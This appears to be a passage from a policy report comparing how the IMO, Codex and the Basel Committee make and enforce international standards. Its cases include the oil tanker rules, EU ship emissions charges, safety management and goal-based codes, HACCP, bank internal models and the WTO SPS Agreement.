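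Prehn finished the study before the vote on the Net-Zero Framework, so the framework is a useful test of the study's findings. The December 2026 talks fit them fairly well. The chair of the greenhouse gas talks proposed the outline that became the basis for further work, and nobody forced a vote even though most of the states that spoke supported the older design. The October 2025 meeting fits less well, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and a majority, rather than the chair, decided the timing. Dominguez called that week's approach "not the normal" and asked members not to repeat it. A chair's control over the agenda probably depends on whether delegates are willing not to challenge it.

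### When large states object

Governments that had no objection to a fire safety amendment often never got round to accepting it, and tacit acceptance stopped their inaction from holding up everyone else. But it can't produce a two-thirds majority for a rule that powerful states oppose. It may even make that majority harder to get, because a country that dislikes a text can't count on years of slow ratification to protect it. The American threats are consistent with this, because the United States had so little tonnage of its own that it had almost no chance of stopping the framework after adoption and had to change other countries' votes beforehand.

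Dominguez defended the decision not to vote in December, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification. His argument is reasonable because a fuel standard depends on governments to certify fuels and check ships' records, and a bare majority can't make the others do this well. Codex's vote on ractopamine ended years of delay, but China and the EU kept their bans.

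Delay can also weaken a rule and make it harder for industry to plan. Pacific island states had already given up a flat levy on emissions to get the 2025 deal. The outline weakens that deal further, yet the United States still rejects any mandatory carbon price. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may weaken the framework's ambition to reach consensus. Meanwhile, shipowners are ordering vessels that will run for decades, and they don't know which fuels the rules will favor. Tuvalu's foreign minister has talked of pursuing the issue elsewhere, for example at the International Court of Justice.

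## How one state's action has forced global shipping rules

A large state can speed up the IMO as well as stall it. After five tanker disasters between 1967 and 2002, the United States or the EU passed or threatened its own law for tankers entering its ports, and the IMO adopted a similar rule for the whole world. Many shipowners accepted this because a tanker that trades worldwide is easier to run under one rule than under several. In the 2020s the EU began charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, but so far the IMO has not adopted a similar charge.

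| Spill | Oil spilled (tonnes) | National or regional pressure | IMO rule | Time from spill to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Torrey Canyon*, March 1967** | 120,000 | US law of 1972 with a 1976 deadline | MARPOL, November 1973 | 6½ years |
| ***Argo Merchant*, December 1976** | 28,000 | US presidential proposals, March 1977 | MARPOL Protocol, February 1978 | 14 months |
| ***Exxon Valdez*, March 1989** | About 35,000 | US law, August 1990 | Double hulls, March 1992 | 3 years |
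| ***Erika*, December 1999** | About 20,000 | European Commission proposal, March 2000 | Faster phase-out, April 2001 | 16 months |
| ***Prestige*, November 2002** | About 63,000 | EU law, July 2003 | Still faster phase-out, December 2003 | 13 months |

### *Torrey Canyon* and *Argo Merchant*

After the *Torrey Canyon* polluted British and French coasts, governments first addressed liability, adopting a treaty in 1969 that made tanker owners strictly liable for spills. Pressure over tanker design came from the United States, where Congress passed the Ports and Waterways Safety Act in July 1972. According to a Coast Guard admiral's speech covered in Maritime Reporter (1973), the law required the Coast Guard to submit its planned tanker standards to international forums such as the IMO's 1973 conference. If other countries did not adopt the principles behind them, the Coast Guard had to impose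 them alone by January 1, 1976.

The conference gave the Americans part of what they wanted. It rejected their proposal for double bottoms, but MARPOL required new tankers able to carry 70,000 tons or more to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, so that crews do not pump oily ballast into the sea. By 1976 only three states had ratified MARPOL. The United States was already applying some of the treaty's provisions to American and foreign tankers in its ports under existing national law, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1976).

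That December the *Argo Merchant*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying 28,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and broke in two. Currents carried almost all of the oil out to sea, but the wreck still caused a political outcry (Maritime Reporter, 2004). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing within a week (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oil Spill off Nantucket, Massachusetts*, 1977). More tanker accidents followed that winter. According to a report from the time, republished in FreightWaves' *Oil spills changed how Americans viewed international maritime*, Americans suddenly cared where a ship was registered, and maritime unions quickly made use of this.

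*The environmental heritage of the Argo Merchant* links these accidents to President Carter's request for stricter tanker rules. In March 1977 Carter proposed requiring segregated ballast tanks on all tankers above 20,000 tons that called at American ports, and double bottoms as well on new ones. An IMO conference in February 1978 adopted the *Protocol to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*, which changed MARPOL before it had taken effect.

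The protocol lowered the threshold for segregated ballast tanks on new crude oil tankers from 70,000 to 20,000 tons, the figure Carter had proposed. It also required builders to place the tanks where they would shield the cargo in a collision or grounding. The protocol gave existing ships easier options, and the conference again did not require double bottoms.

### *Exxon Valdez* and the double hull

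A double hull surrounds a tanker's cargo tanks with two layers of steel separated by a gap, so damage to the outer layer doesn't necessarily release oil. The United States made double hulls compulsory after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, when Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 without waiting for an international agreement. New tankers ordered after June 30, 1990 needed double hulls to trade in American waters, and existing single-hull tankers had to stop trading there on a schedule that began in 1995. The law excluded most large single-hull tankers from 2010, and those with a double bottom or double sides from 2015 at the latest.

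In November 1990 the United States asked the IMO for an international double-hull requirement. The IMO committee adopted one in March 1992. It applied to new tankers ordered from July 6, 1993, about three years later than under American law. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe two other differences between the international and American rules in a review.

The IMO gave existing ships more time. Large single-hull tankers had to convert or retire 30 years after delivery, so the last of them could have sailed until 2026, as the European Union (2002) later pointed out. The IMO also allowed other designs that prevented pollution equally well.

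The main alternative to the double hull was the mid-deck tanker, in which a horizontal deck divides the cargo. If a rock pierces the bottom, the sea presses harder on the hole than the shallow layer of oil does, so water flows in instead of oil flowing out. In December 1992 the Coast Guard nevertheless advised Congress to accept only double hulls, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*. Owners could build mid-deck tankers under the IMO rule but could not expect to use them for American trade, and double hulls became the industry standard.

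The United States had pushed for this global rule but did not accept it for itself. In February 2002, it filed a declaration with the IMO that the Oil Pollution Act would remain the standard for tankers in its waters until it expressly approved the 1992 and 2001 amendments (Marine Link, 2002).

### *Erika* and *Prestige*

Under the American law and the 1992 IMO rule, an old tanker could be barred from the United States as too dangerous but still be legal almost everywhere else. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker, broke up off Brittany. Three months later the European Commission proposed a much faster phase-out of single-hull tankers using EU ports. The IMO adopted a faster timetable in April 2001, before the proposal had become law, and the EU law of February 2002 matched it. Both timetables were weaker than the Commission's original proposal.

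The *Prestige*, also a single-hull tanker aged 26, sank off Spain nine months later carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Under the timetable just agreed, it could have sailed until March 2005. Spain banned such ships from its ports when they carried heavy oil. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), published about a month after the sinking, returned to the dates governments had rejected after *Erika*.

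The table gives the final year of operation for three categories of single-hull tanker. Category 1 covers large tankers without protective ballast tanks, mostly built before 1982. Category 2 covers large tankers with these tanks, and category 3 covers smaller tankers.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IMO rule, 1992** | 2007, in some cases 2012 | 2026 | None |
| **Commission proposal, 2000** | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
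| **IMO rule, 2001, and EU law, 2002** | 2007 | 2015 | 2015 |
| **EU law, July 2003** | 2005 | 2010 | 2010 |
| **IMO rule, December 2003** | 2005 | 2010 | 2010 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) also banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from EU ports, whatever their flag. The ban took effect on October 21, 2003 for ships above 5,000 tons. Maritime Reporter's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003) reports that two days later William O'Neil, then the IMO's Secretary-General, publicly complained that the EU had bypassed the IMO. O'Neil said the IMO had responded well after *Erika* and had already agreed to a special session that December to consider the Europeans' proposals.

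The special session adopted nearly the same dates. For ships in categories 2 and 3, the two timetables match year by year from 2005, based on a comparison with the IMO's explanation, reprinted in Marineshelf's *Single-hull oil tanker phase-out* (2012). For example, the deadline for a tanker delivered in 1982 was 2008 under both.

The IMO rule, however, had looser exceptions than the EU's. Flag states could let many single-hull tankers keep operating until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first, if they passed a special inspection. Flag states could also exempt ships carrying some of the lighter crude oils classed as heavy. In return, port states could refuse entry to ships with such extensions. This let the EU keep its stricter rule at its own ports and let countries that still needed the old ships go on using them.

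A ban on entering EU ports would not have stopped the *Prestige* from passing Spain, because it had loaded its cargo in Russia and in Latvia, which was not yet an EU member, and was on its way to Asia. A global rule, by contrast, could take such ships out of service.

### Why the pressure worked

It helped that tanker owners could not easily do without American and European ports. The European Commission estimated that trade to and from EU ports made up about 28% of the world tanker trade. An owner could send an old ship elsewhere, but a ship barred from both markets would presumably earn less and be harder to sell.

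Inspectors could also check whether a ship complied when it arrived. A tanker's papers give its delivery date and hull type, which do not change between voyages, so the EU could learn whether a ship was 23 years old without the flag state's cooperation.

Finally, the industry preferred one global rule, and by 2003 many owners had already paid for the double hulls it required. Double-hull ships made up 6% of the tanker fleet in 1991 and 51% at the end of 2002, according to figures from INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, reprinted by the European Commission. Owners of new ships had reason to welcome a rule that forced their competitors' older ships out of service.

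The history of double bottoms suggests that the threat mattered and that a law worked better than a threat, although the spills embarrassed governments everywhere and might have changed the IMO's rules on their own. The United States asked for double bottoms in 1973 and 1978 and failed both times. After US law required complete double hulls, the IMO agreed to them in 1992, within about a year and a half of the law's passage. According to TradeWinds, critics still expected the rule to be ineffective and to cause turmoil in the market.

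### Europe's charge on emissions

The EU has tried something similar with greenhouse gases, and its first step worked. In 2015 it adopted a law requiring large ships that use European ports to report their emissions, and the IMO then set up its own system to collect data on ships' fuel use. The European system started in January 2018 and the global one a year later, according to the European Commission.

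In January 2024 the EU extended its emissions trading system to ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above, under any flag. The system covers all carbon dioxide emitted in EU ports and on voyages between them, and half of that emitted on voyages to or from ports outside the EU. Shipping companies must buy one allowance per tonne, and the total supply of allowances shrinks over time. Companies had to buy allowances for 40% of their reported emissions for 2024 and 70% for 2025, and the share is 100% from 2026. They reported 89.8 million tonnes for 2024, according to IIMS's *New EU ETS rules take effect from January 2026*, so they owed about 36 million allowances.

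A second law, FuelEU Maritime, has applied since January 2025. It limits the greenhouse gases ships may emit per unit of energy they use, including emissions from producing the fuel. The required cut starts at 2% and reaches 80% by 2050, according to the European Commission.

For two years the IMO seemed to be following the EU. The EU adopted its shipping charge in May 2023. That July the IMO agreed to develop a fuel standard and an emissions price, and in April 2025 it approved a draft of both, the Net-Zero Framework. Then the United States threatened the framework's supporters, and adoption stalled. In India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, researchers at University College London cite the countries that changed their positions as evidence that the threats worked.

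This opposition is probably the most important difference from the tanker cases. In 2003 the United States only reserved its position on the double-hull amendments, and its delegates said it might be able to join the heavy oil rule. No country with a large market threatened to punish governments for supporting the EU.

The financial effects also differ. Shipowners paid shipyards for double hulls, but an emissions price would collect money from shipping and redistribute it between countries, and a shift to cleaner fuels would reduce oil exporters' sales. Gao reports that the United States proposed a voluntary reward mechanism instead.

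The EU's leverage is also weaker because its charge applies to voyages, not ships. A hull requirement affects a tanker wherever it sails, but under the EU's charge an owner can send efficient ships to Europe and use dirtier ones elsewhere. The 89.8 million tonnes of emissions that companies reported for 2024 equal only about 8% of the world fleet's emissions in 2018.

A ship can also shorten the part of a voyage that the EU counts by stopping on the way. Suppose a container ship emits 2,000 tonnes between Asia and Spain, 200 of them after a stop in North Africa (figures chosen for illustration). The company needs 1,000 allowances if the EU counts the whole voyage, but only 100 if it counts just the last leg.

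The EU therefore lists nearby ports where a container ship's stop does not count as the end of a voyage. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending the list. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, objected that the extension could penalize ports within 150 nautical miles of the EU simply for having deep water, long berths and large cranes.

Shipowners still want a single global rule, but the EU has not promised to withdraw its own if they get one. Under the EU's *Article 3gg Reporting and review* (2023), the Commission must report on any global measure within 18 months of its adoption and before it starts to operate. The Commission must compare the measure with the Paris climate agreement and the EU's own system, and may then propose changes.

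The Commission's July 2026 proposal keeps a review, now meant to avoid double payment, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026). The European shipowners' association had gone further, asking for a clear statement that the EU measures were transitional and would end once the IMO had a deal (ECSA, 2026).

The EU has good reason not to promise this, since governments could then end a stronger European rule by adopting a weak IMO one. But without the promise, shipowners might have to pay under both rules, which makes a global deal less attractive to them. In December 2026, the International Chamber of Shipping repeated that an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon pricing, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Bureau Veritas' *ETS, MRV and Fuel EU Maritime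 Revision Proposal* (2026) estimates that the EU institutions will probably settle the new proposals in 2027. The IMO hopes to agree its own rule the same year.

### Objections to acting alone

O'Neil mainly argued that shipping is international and needs global standards. Flag states also join treaties such as MARPOL on the understanding that their ships can trade if they meet the agreed rules, and a stricter port rule takes away part of that benefit. The EU replied that it was setting conditions for using its ports. When it notified the IMO of the 2003 law, it cited an article of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on such conditions. That reply is stronger for hull rules than for the emissions charge, which also counts fuel that ships burn on the high seas.

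Some countries bear the costs of rules they had little say in. At the December 2003 session, several delegations feared that the ban on heavy oil in single-hull tankers would endanger their crude exports, according to the IMO committee's report. Panama warned that there were too few qualified people to carry out the extra inspections. These countries could at least bargain over the rule at the IMO, which they could not do with the American law of 1990. One result of the bargaining was the exemption for lighter heavy crudes.

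Yet waiting for the IMO can harm other people. The *Prestige* was still at sea while the EU and the IMO followed the slower timetable of 2001. The later rule also helped countries with little market power by removing old tankers from their coasts, although the extensions delayed this in places that kept accepting the ships.

The objection that this method favors large markets is harder to answer. Pacific island states have pressed for a price on shipping emissions for years, but few ships need their ports, so threatening to close them would have little effect. The United States and the EU can make effective threats whether or not their proposal is the best one. The American threats of 2025 showed that a large market can also use this power to stop a rule that most governments support.

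## Fixed specifications, management systems and self-measured risk

The double-hull rule specified what tanker owners had to build, which made it easy to enforce but left little room for alternatives such as the mid-deck tanker. Regulators call such a rule prescriptive because it fixes a design, a piece of equipment or a number. A goal-based standard fixes the safety result, such as how much oil a tanker may spill if it runs aground, and leaves the company to find a way to achieve that result and prove that the method works. A management rule lets the company decide how to work safely but requires it to write down its methods, follow them and let someone check.

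Since the late 1980s, all three bodies have given companies more of these kinds of freedom. The Basel Committee went furthest by letting large banks calculate their own risk, but it has since withdrawn part of that freedom.

### From lifeboats to safety management

Many SOLAS rules are still prescriptive. Governments agreed the first version of SOLAS in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank with too few lifeboats, and lifeboat tests remain very exact. Under a test in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a lifeboat's release mechanism should withstand six times its maximum working load.

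Rules about equipment do little to correct careless management. On March 6, 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized. The British accident record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The master could not see them from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had reported a problem. The company's standing orders did not cover closing the doors, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* (Sekine, 2022), and its managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light. IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* quotes Lord Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, as calling the management failures "the disease of sloppiness".

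The IMO responded with a prescriptive rule requiring lights on the bridge to show whether such doors are shut. But a light prevents only one kind of mistake, so the IMO also began work on guidelines for managing ferries. In April 1990 a fire on another ferry, the *Scandinavian Star*, killed 159 people between Norway and Denmark. Many of the crew were new to the ship and had held no fire drill together. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2023) links the fire to a further increase in regulators' attention. The IMO adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in November 1993, and it became mandatory in stages from 1998.

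Under the IMO code, a company must have a written safety policy, procedures for the main tasks on board, and clear lines of authority between ship and shore. It must also have procedures for reporting and investigating accidents and preventing a repeat. It has to plan for emergencies, hold drills, and brief new crew on their duties in a language they understand. Someone ashore must monitor safety on each ship and have direct access to top management. The *Herald*'s captains had no such person to go to when managers turned down their request.

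The company audits itself at least once a year, if possible with auditors from outside the department they are checking. The flag state then checks the company and its ships, or authorizes a classification society to do so. Two certificates result:

| | Document of Compliance | Safety Management Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder** | The company, for named types of ship | Each ship |
| **Longest validity** | 5 years | 5 years |
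| **Checks during that time** | Every year | At least one |
| **Grounds for withdrawal** | A major failure to comply, or no request for the annual check | The same, or loss of the company's document |

A company that loses its Document of Compliance therefore also loses all the ship certificates that depend on that document. Before issuing either certificate for the first time, auditors need evidence that the system has worked for at least three months, according to IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023).

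The guidelines also advise flag states not to prescribe particular management methods, because companies might then adopt "solutions prepared by others" that don't suit their own ships. But the guidelines accept that an auditor can determine only whether a system meets the code's requirements, not whether it achieves its general safety objectives. An audit can easily expose a company with no procedure for closing the bow doors, but it is less likely to expose one whose crew signs the checklist without looking at the doors.

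### Goals for tankers and bulk carriers

For a long time the IMO left most details of a ship's structure to classification societies. Each society published its own rules on matters such as the thickness of steel plates, and the IMO did not check them. In 2002 the Bahamas and Greece proposed that the IMO set goals for ship construction that would allow new designs but keep a properly maintained ship safe for its whole working life. The resulting standards for tankers and bulk carriers have five tiers:

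| Tier | Content | Who writes or does it |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Goals, such as a hull that stays safe throughout its design life | IMO |
| **II** | Functional requirements, such as a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions | IMO |
| **III** | Verification that detailed rules meet Tiers I and II | IMO audit teams |
| **IV** | Detailed rules, such as formulas for plate thickness | Classification societies or flag states |
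| **V** | Industry standards and shipyard practice | Industry |

The Maritime Safety Committee approved the first two tiers in May 2006 while it was still working on the third, Marine Link reported at the time. The committee adopted the standards in 2010. They apply to tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 meters long whose owners signed the building contract on or after July 1, 2016, according to IMO's *Goal-based standards*.

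A shipyard still works mostly with fixed rules, because a classification society tells it how thick to make the steel. The societies have more freedom, since they can write different rules as long as those rules meet the same requirements.

The IMO's Secretary-General sends a team of experts nominated by member states to verify those rules. The IMO's *Guidelines for Verification of Conformity with Goal-Based Ship Construction Standards* (2010) distinguish a non-conformity, where a rule fails a requirement, from an observation, a lesser finding that still rests on evidence. The Maritime Safety Committee decides whether to accept the team's report. In 2016 it confirmed the rules of the first 12 societies. Kitack Lim, then the Secretary-General, said the IMO had no direct oversight of the societies' structural rules before then, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Endorses Common Structural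 Rules*.

The audits continue because societies keep changing their rules. In May 2026 the committee confirmed that the rules of 14 organizations still complied, after an audit of changes made from 2022 to 2024. It also accepted that Indonesia's society, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, had corrected ten non-conformities from its first audit. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one delegation disputed one of the corrections because the society seemed to be using newer wave data without having documented the consequences.

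Wave data determine the forces that a hull must be designed to survive, so new data can change how much steel a ship needs even if the functional requirement stays the same. Only someone who can follow the calculation would notice the difference. The committee accepted the correction but asked the auditors to clarify their conclusion.

### Goals for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS, which can operate to some degree without human involvement. Some have a crew that does only part of the work, while people ashore control others from a remote operations center. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), and the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable.

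The code's overall aim is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". Its first two parts contain general principles and rules on matters such as certificates and staffing. The third part sets a goal for each subject, followed by functional requirements and, for many of these, the performance that the IMO expects. For navigation, the goal is to "provide for safe navigation". One functional requirement under this goal is that the navigation system has a means of avoiding collisions in line with the international collision rules. The expected performance is that any change of course or speed is timely, rests on an assessment of the risk, and does not create another intolerable danger.

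The code does not fix how far away the system must detect another ship or when its own ship must turn. Designers can therefore use any sensors or software that work, but the flag state has to judge what counts as timely. Approval runs from a preliminary design through testing to a final decision, and continues once the ship is operating. A company may test some systems in simulation, but simulation can't replace a full-scale test. Each ship needs its own certificate, and each remote operations center needs one for every ship it operates. The flag state may have to reconsider its approval if a center that controls one ship takes on a second.

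The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code, adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. Several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group ran out of time to decide how the IMO would collect the experience, so the committee left this for its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the dates of that session as December 14–18, 2026.

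### A control point for milk

Codex can fix a number for pesticide residues because a laboratory can measure them in finished food. Testing works less well for bacteria, which may be present in only a few packages. Suppose that one milk carton in 1,000 contains harmful bacteria and an inspector tests 60 cartons picked at random. The chance of finding at least one bad carton is:

**1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = about 5.8%**

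An inspector would have to open about 3,000 cartons to have a 95% chance of finding contamination. Controlling the process that kills the bacteria makes more sense.

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method for doing this. The American food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts. Codex adopted guidelines for it in 1993 and now includes them in its general principles of food hygiene. The company works out what could make its food dangerous and finds the steps where control is essential, which are the critical control points. In a dairy, pasteurization is one of them:

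| Element | What the dairy does |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Identifies disease-causing bacteria in raw milk |
| **Critical control point** | Heats the milk and sends it through a holding tube |
| **Critical limit** | Keeps all the milk at 72°C or more for at least 15 seconds |
| **Monitoring** | Records the temperature at the end of the tube and controls the pump speed |
| **Corrective action** | Uses an automatic valve to send underheated milk back |
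| **Verification** | Checks the thermometer and tests the milk for an enzyme that pasteurization destroys |
| **Records** | Keeps temperature charts, test results and notes of any failure |

Pump speed matters as much as temperature because it determines how long the milk is held. As an illustration, if the tube holds 25 liters and milk flows through it at 5,000 liters an hour, the average holding time is 25 ÷ 5,000 of an hour, or 18 seconds. Milk in the middle of the tube moves faster. If the fastest milk takes five-sixths of the average time, it spends exactly 15 seconds in the tube. Any increase in pump speed would then reduce its holding time below the 15-second limit, even if the thermometer still showed 72°C.

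HACCP lets the dairy draw up its own plan but still relies on some fixed numbers, such as 72°C for 15 seconds, a widely used minimum that also appears in a Codex code of practice for milk. Makers of less common foods may have to find evidence for their own limits. That is hard for a small bakery without a microbiologist, so authorities and trade associations often supply model plans. The IMO discourages such ready-made solutions for shipping companies, but a small food business may have no better option.

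Codex leaves the auditing of these plans to national inspectors and to private certifiers hired by food companies or their customers. An auditor who only compares the records with the plan will miss a hazard that the plan leaves out. In 2008 hundreds of thousands of Chinese children fell ill because suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk to make it seem richer in protein. Pasteurization does not remove melamine, so a dairy could have met its critical limit for pasteurization every day and still sold contaminated milk.

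### Why Basel let banks use their own models

Under Basel I, nearly every loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid multinational as for one to a struggling builder, though the builder paid more interest. Banks therefore had a reason to sell their safest loans and keep the risky ones. Large banks already estimated each borrower's risk to price their loans, and supervisors wanted capital rules to reflect those estimates. They also hoped the prospect of lower capital requirements would encourage banks to measure risk better.

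Basel II, agreed in 2004, therefore introduced the internal ratings-based approach. With its supervisor's approval, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose in a default. The bank enters its estimates into a formula that the Committee wrote, which sets the risk weight.

Take a loan of $100 million to a large company, with two and a half years to run and an expected loss of 45% of the loan in a default. These are the results of the 2004 formula, before the multiplier of 1.06:

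| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 92% | $7.4 million |
| **0.5%** | 70% | $5.6 million |
| **0.1%** | 30% | $2.4 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% thus needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan.

A supervisor would struggle to prove such an estimate wrong, because large companies rarely default. Suppose a bank has lent to 500 companies and puts each one's probability of default at 0.1%, but the true figure is 0.2%. If defaults are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, at the bank's figure and 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%, at the true one. A year without defaults would be unremarkable in either case, so the supervisor could learn little from it about which figure is right.

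### Identical loans, different answers

The Basel Committee tested how much these estimates differed and published the results in July 2013. It asked 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess the same borrowers, including governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were.

The Committee then calculated how far these differences could move the ratio of a bank with 10% capital. The ratio moved about two percentage points in either direction for the most extreme banks, and by no more than one point for 22 of the 32. Suppose two banks have identical loans and $10 billion of capital each, but one reports a ratio of 12% and the other 8%. The first has put its risk-weighted assets at $83 billion and the second at $125 billion. An investor comparing the ratios would wrongly conclude that the first bank was much safer.

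The test concentrated on borrowers that seldom default, whose risk is hardest to estimate, so its results are weaker evidence about credit cards or home loans. The Committee also compared the actual assets of more than 100 banks and found that real differences in risk explained up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights. Much of the rest came from the banks' and supervisors' own practices.

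The comparison could not show whether banks with low estimates were gaming the rules or had honestly reached a different answer. Evidence from Germany points at least partly to gaming. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared loans for which German banks used their own models with loans still under the standardized approach. The models underestimated defaults, yet the banks charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests that loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models implied.

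### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can gain from its models. A bank that uses them must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standardized approaches. It then applies the output floor:

**risk-weighted assets = the larger of the modelled figure and 72.5% × the standardized figure**

Suppose a bank has $6 billion of capital, and its risk-weighted assets are $60 billion according to its models and $100 billion under the standardized approaches. The floor is 72.5% of $100 billion, or $72.5 billion. Because the floor is higher than the modelled figure, the bank must use the floor instead.

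| | Without the floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-weighted assets** | $60 billion | $72.5 billion |
| **Minimum capital at 8%** | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| **Ratio with $6 billion of capital** | 10% | 8.3% |

The bank needs $1 billion more capital to meet the minimum. If its models had produced $80 billion, the floor would have made no difference. The percentage rises in steps to 72.5% in 2028 under the Committee's timetable, which some members have changed. The same package banned models for some risks. For loans to large companies and banks, lenders may still estimate the probability of default, but no longer how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

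The main objection to the floor is that some banks have low modelled figures because their loans are safe. The floor can also bring back the problem with Basel I. If two companies have the same standardized weight, a bank at the floor needs equal capital for loans to either one, so it has a reason to lend to the riskier company at a higher interest rate. Both points are valid, but the alternative is to rely on models that produced very different figures for identical loans. The 72.5% figure was a compromise, after the Committee had consulted in 2016 on a range from 60% to 90%.

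### What flexible rules need

A flexible rule works only as well as the person who checks compliance with it. An inspector can use a test rig to check whether a lifeboat hook holds six times its load, but a supervisor reviewing a bank's model must understand it almost as well as the people who built it. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for a trading unit in London, and the unit's reported risk fell by about half. A US Senate inquiry later found that the bank's regulator had not questioned the change. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, and the bank discovered that one of the model's spreadsheets divided by a sum when it should have divided by an average.

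Verifiers can also have conflicts of interest. Shipowners pay classification societies and can switch to another, and the IMO's audits of construction standards cover the societies' rules, not each surveyor's work on a ship. Expertise is scarce too. During the talks on the MASS Code, delegates pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical staff to oversee autonomous ships, yet any country with a registry may have to approve one.

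Regulators also need comparable measurements. The Basel Committee only learned how far banks' estimates differed when it gave them identical borrowers to assess. Safety management audits have no equivalent test, because auditors don't produce figures that can be compared across companies. The MASS Code could have the same problem, because each flag state decides whether an autonomous ship is as safe as a conventional one. The IMO's planned reporting template would help if every country has to report the same data.

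Finally, a flexible rule needs a backstop that does not depend on the company's judgement, in case that judgement is wrong. The leverage ratio meets this condition because it ignores risk weights. So does the manual override in the IMO code for autonomous ships, which should be independent of the system it controls. The dairy's valve does not fully meet it, because it relies on the same thermometer as the rest of the process, so the dairy also tests the milk for the enzyme. But a strict backstop limits what a company can gain from better judgement. If Basel had set the output floor at 100%, no bank could have lowered its requirement by measuring risk better. At 72.5%, a bank can still reduce its risk-weighted assets by up to 27.5%.

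## Whether an international standard is a minimum or a maximum

The Basel capital rules are a minimum, and a bank supervisor may demand more capital without anyone's permission. A Codex standard is closer to a maximum level of protection, which states may exceed only with special justification. A food regulator that allows less of a residue than Codex does may therefore have to defend that choice before the WTO. Codex and Basel texts are both voluntary, so the difference comes from the law around them. An IMO rule can be either a minimum or a maximum for a state, depending on whether the ship is registered there, calling at one of its ports or only passing its coast.

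### What changed for Codex in 1995

Governments were once supposed to tell Codex whether they accepted each standard and to explain any differences, but a government that refused faced no penalty. The SPS Agreement, which took effect on January 1, 1995, gave Codex standards legal weight without changing their text. It covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and disease, and it lets one WTO member challenge another's measures.

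The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* names Codex in its preamble. Article 3 explains how national measures relate to international standards:

- Under Article 3.1, members must base their measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement allows otherwise.
- Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed lawful.
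- Under Article 3.3, a member may choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification or follows the agreement's rules on assessing risk.

Suppose Codex allows 10 µg of a drug per kilogram of beef. A country that sets its limit at 10 has little to fear from a WTO case. A country that sets it at 2 needs a risk assessment that supports the lower figure. But a country that allows 50, or has no limit at all, does not keep out any beef that meets the Codex standard, so exporters have no reason to complain. The agreement therefore restrains governments that want more protection than Codex recommends, but it does not require other governments to provide the protection Codex recommends.

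### The beef hormone dispute

In 1988 the European Community, a predecessor of the EU, banned six hormones used to speed cattle growth. Starting in January 1989, the ban applied to imported meat. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) estimates that American farmers use such hormones on about two-thirds of their cattle. It traces the ban partly to public alarm over the illegal use of another hormone in French veal, but adds that European farmers feared cheap imports at a time of large beef surpluses. The United States retaliated with 100% duties on European goods worth about $93 million a year.

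Codex voted down limits for the hormones in 1991. By the time it considered them again in July 1995, a Codex standard could count in a trade case. EU countries asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference later that year and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The decision covered five of the six hormones, though Codex considered a numerical limit unnecessary for the three natural ones.

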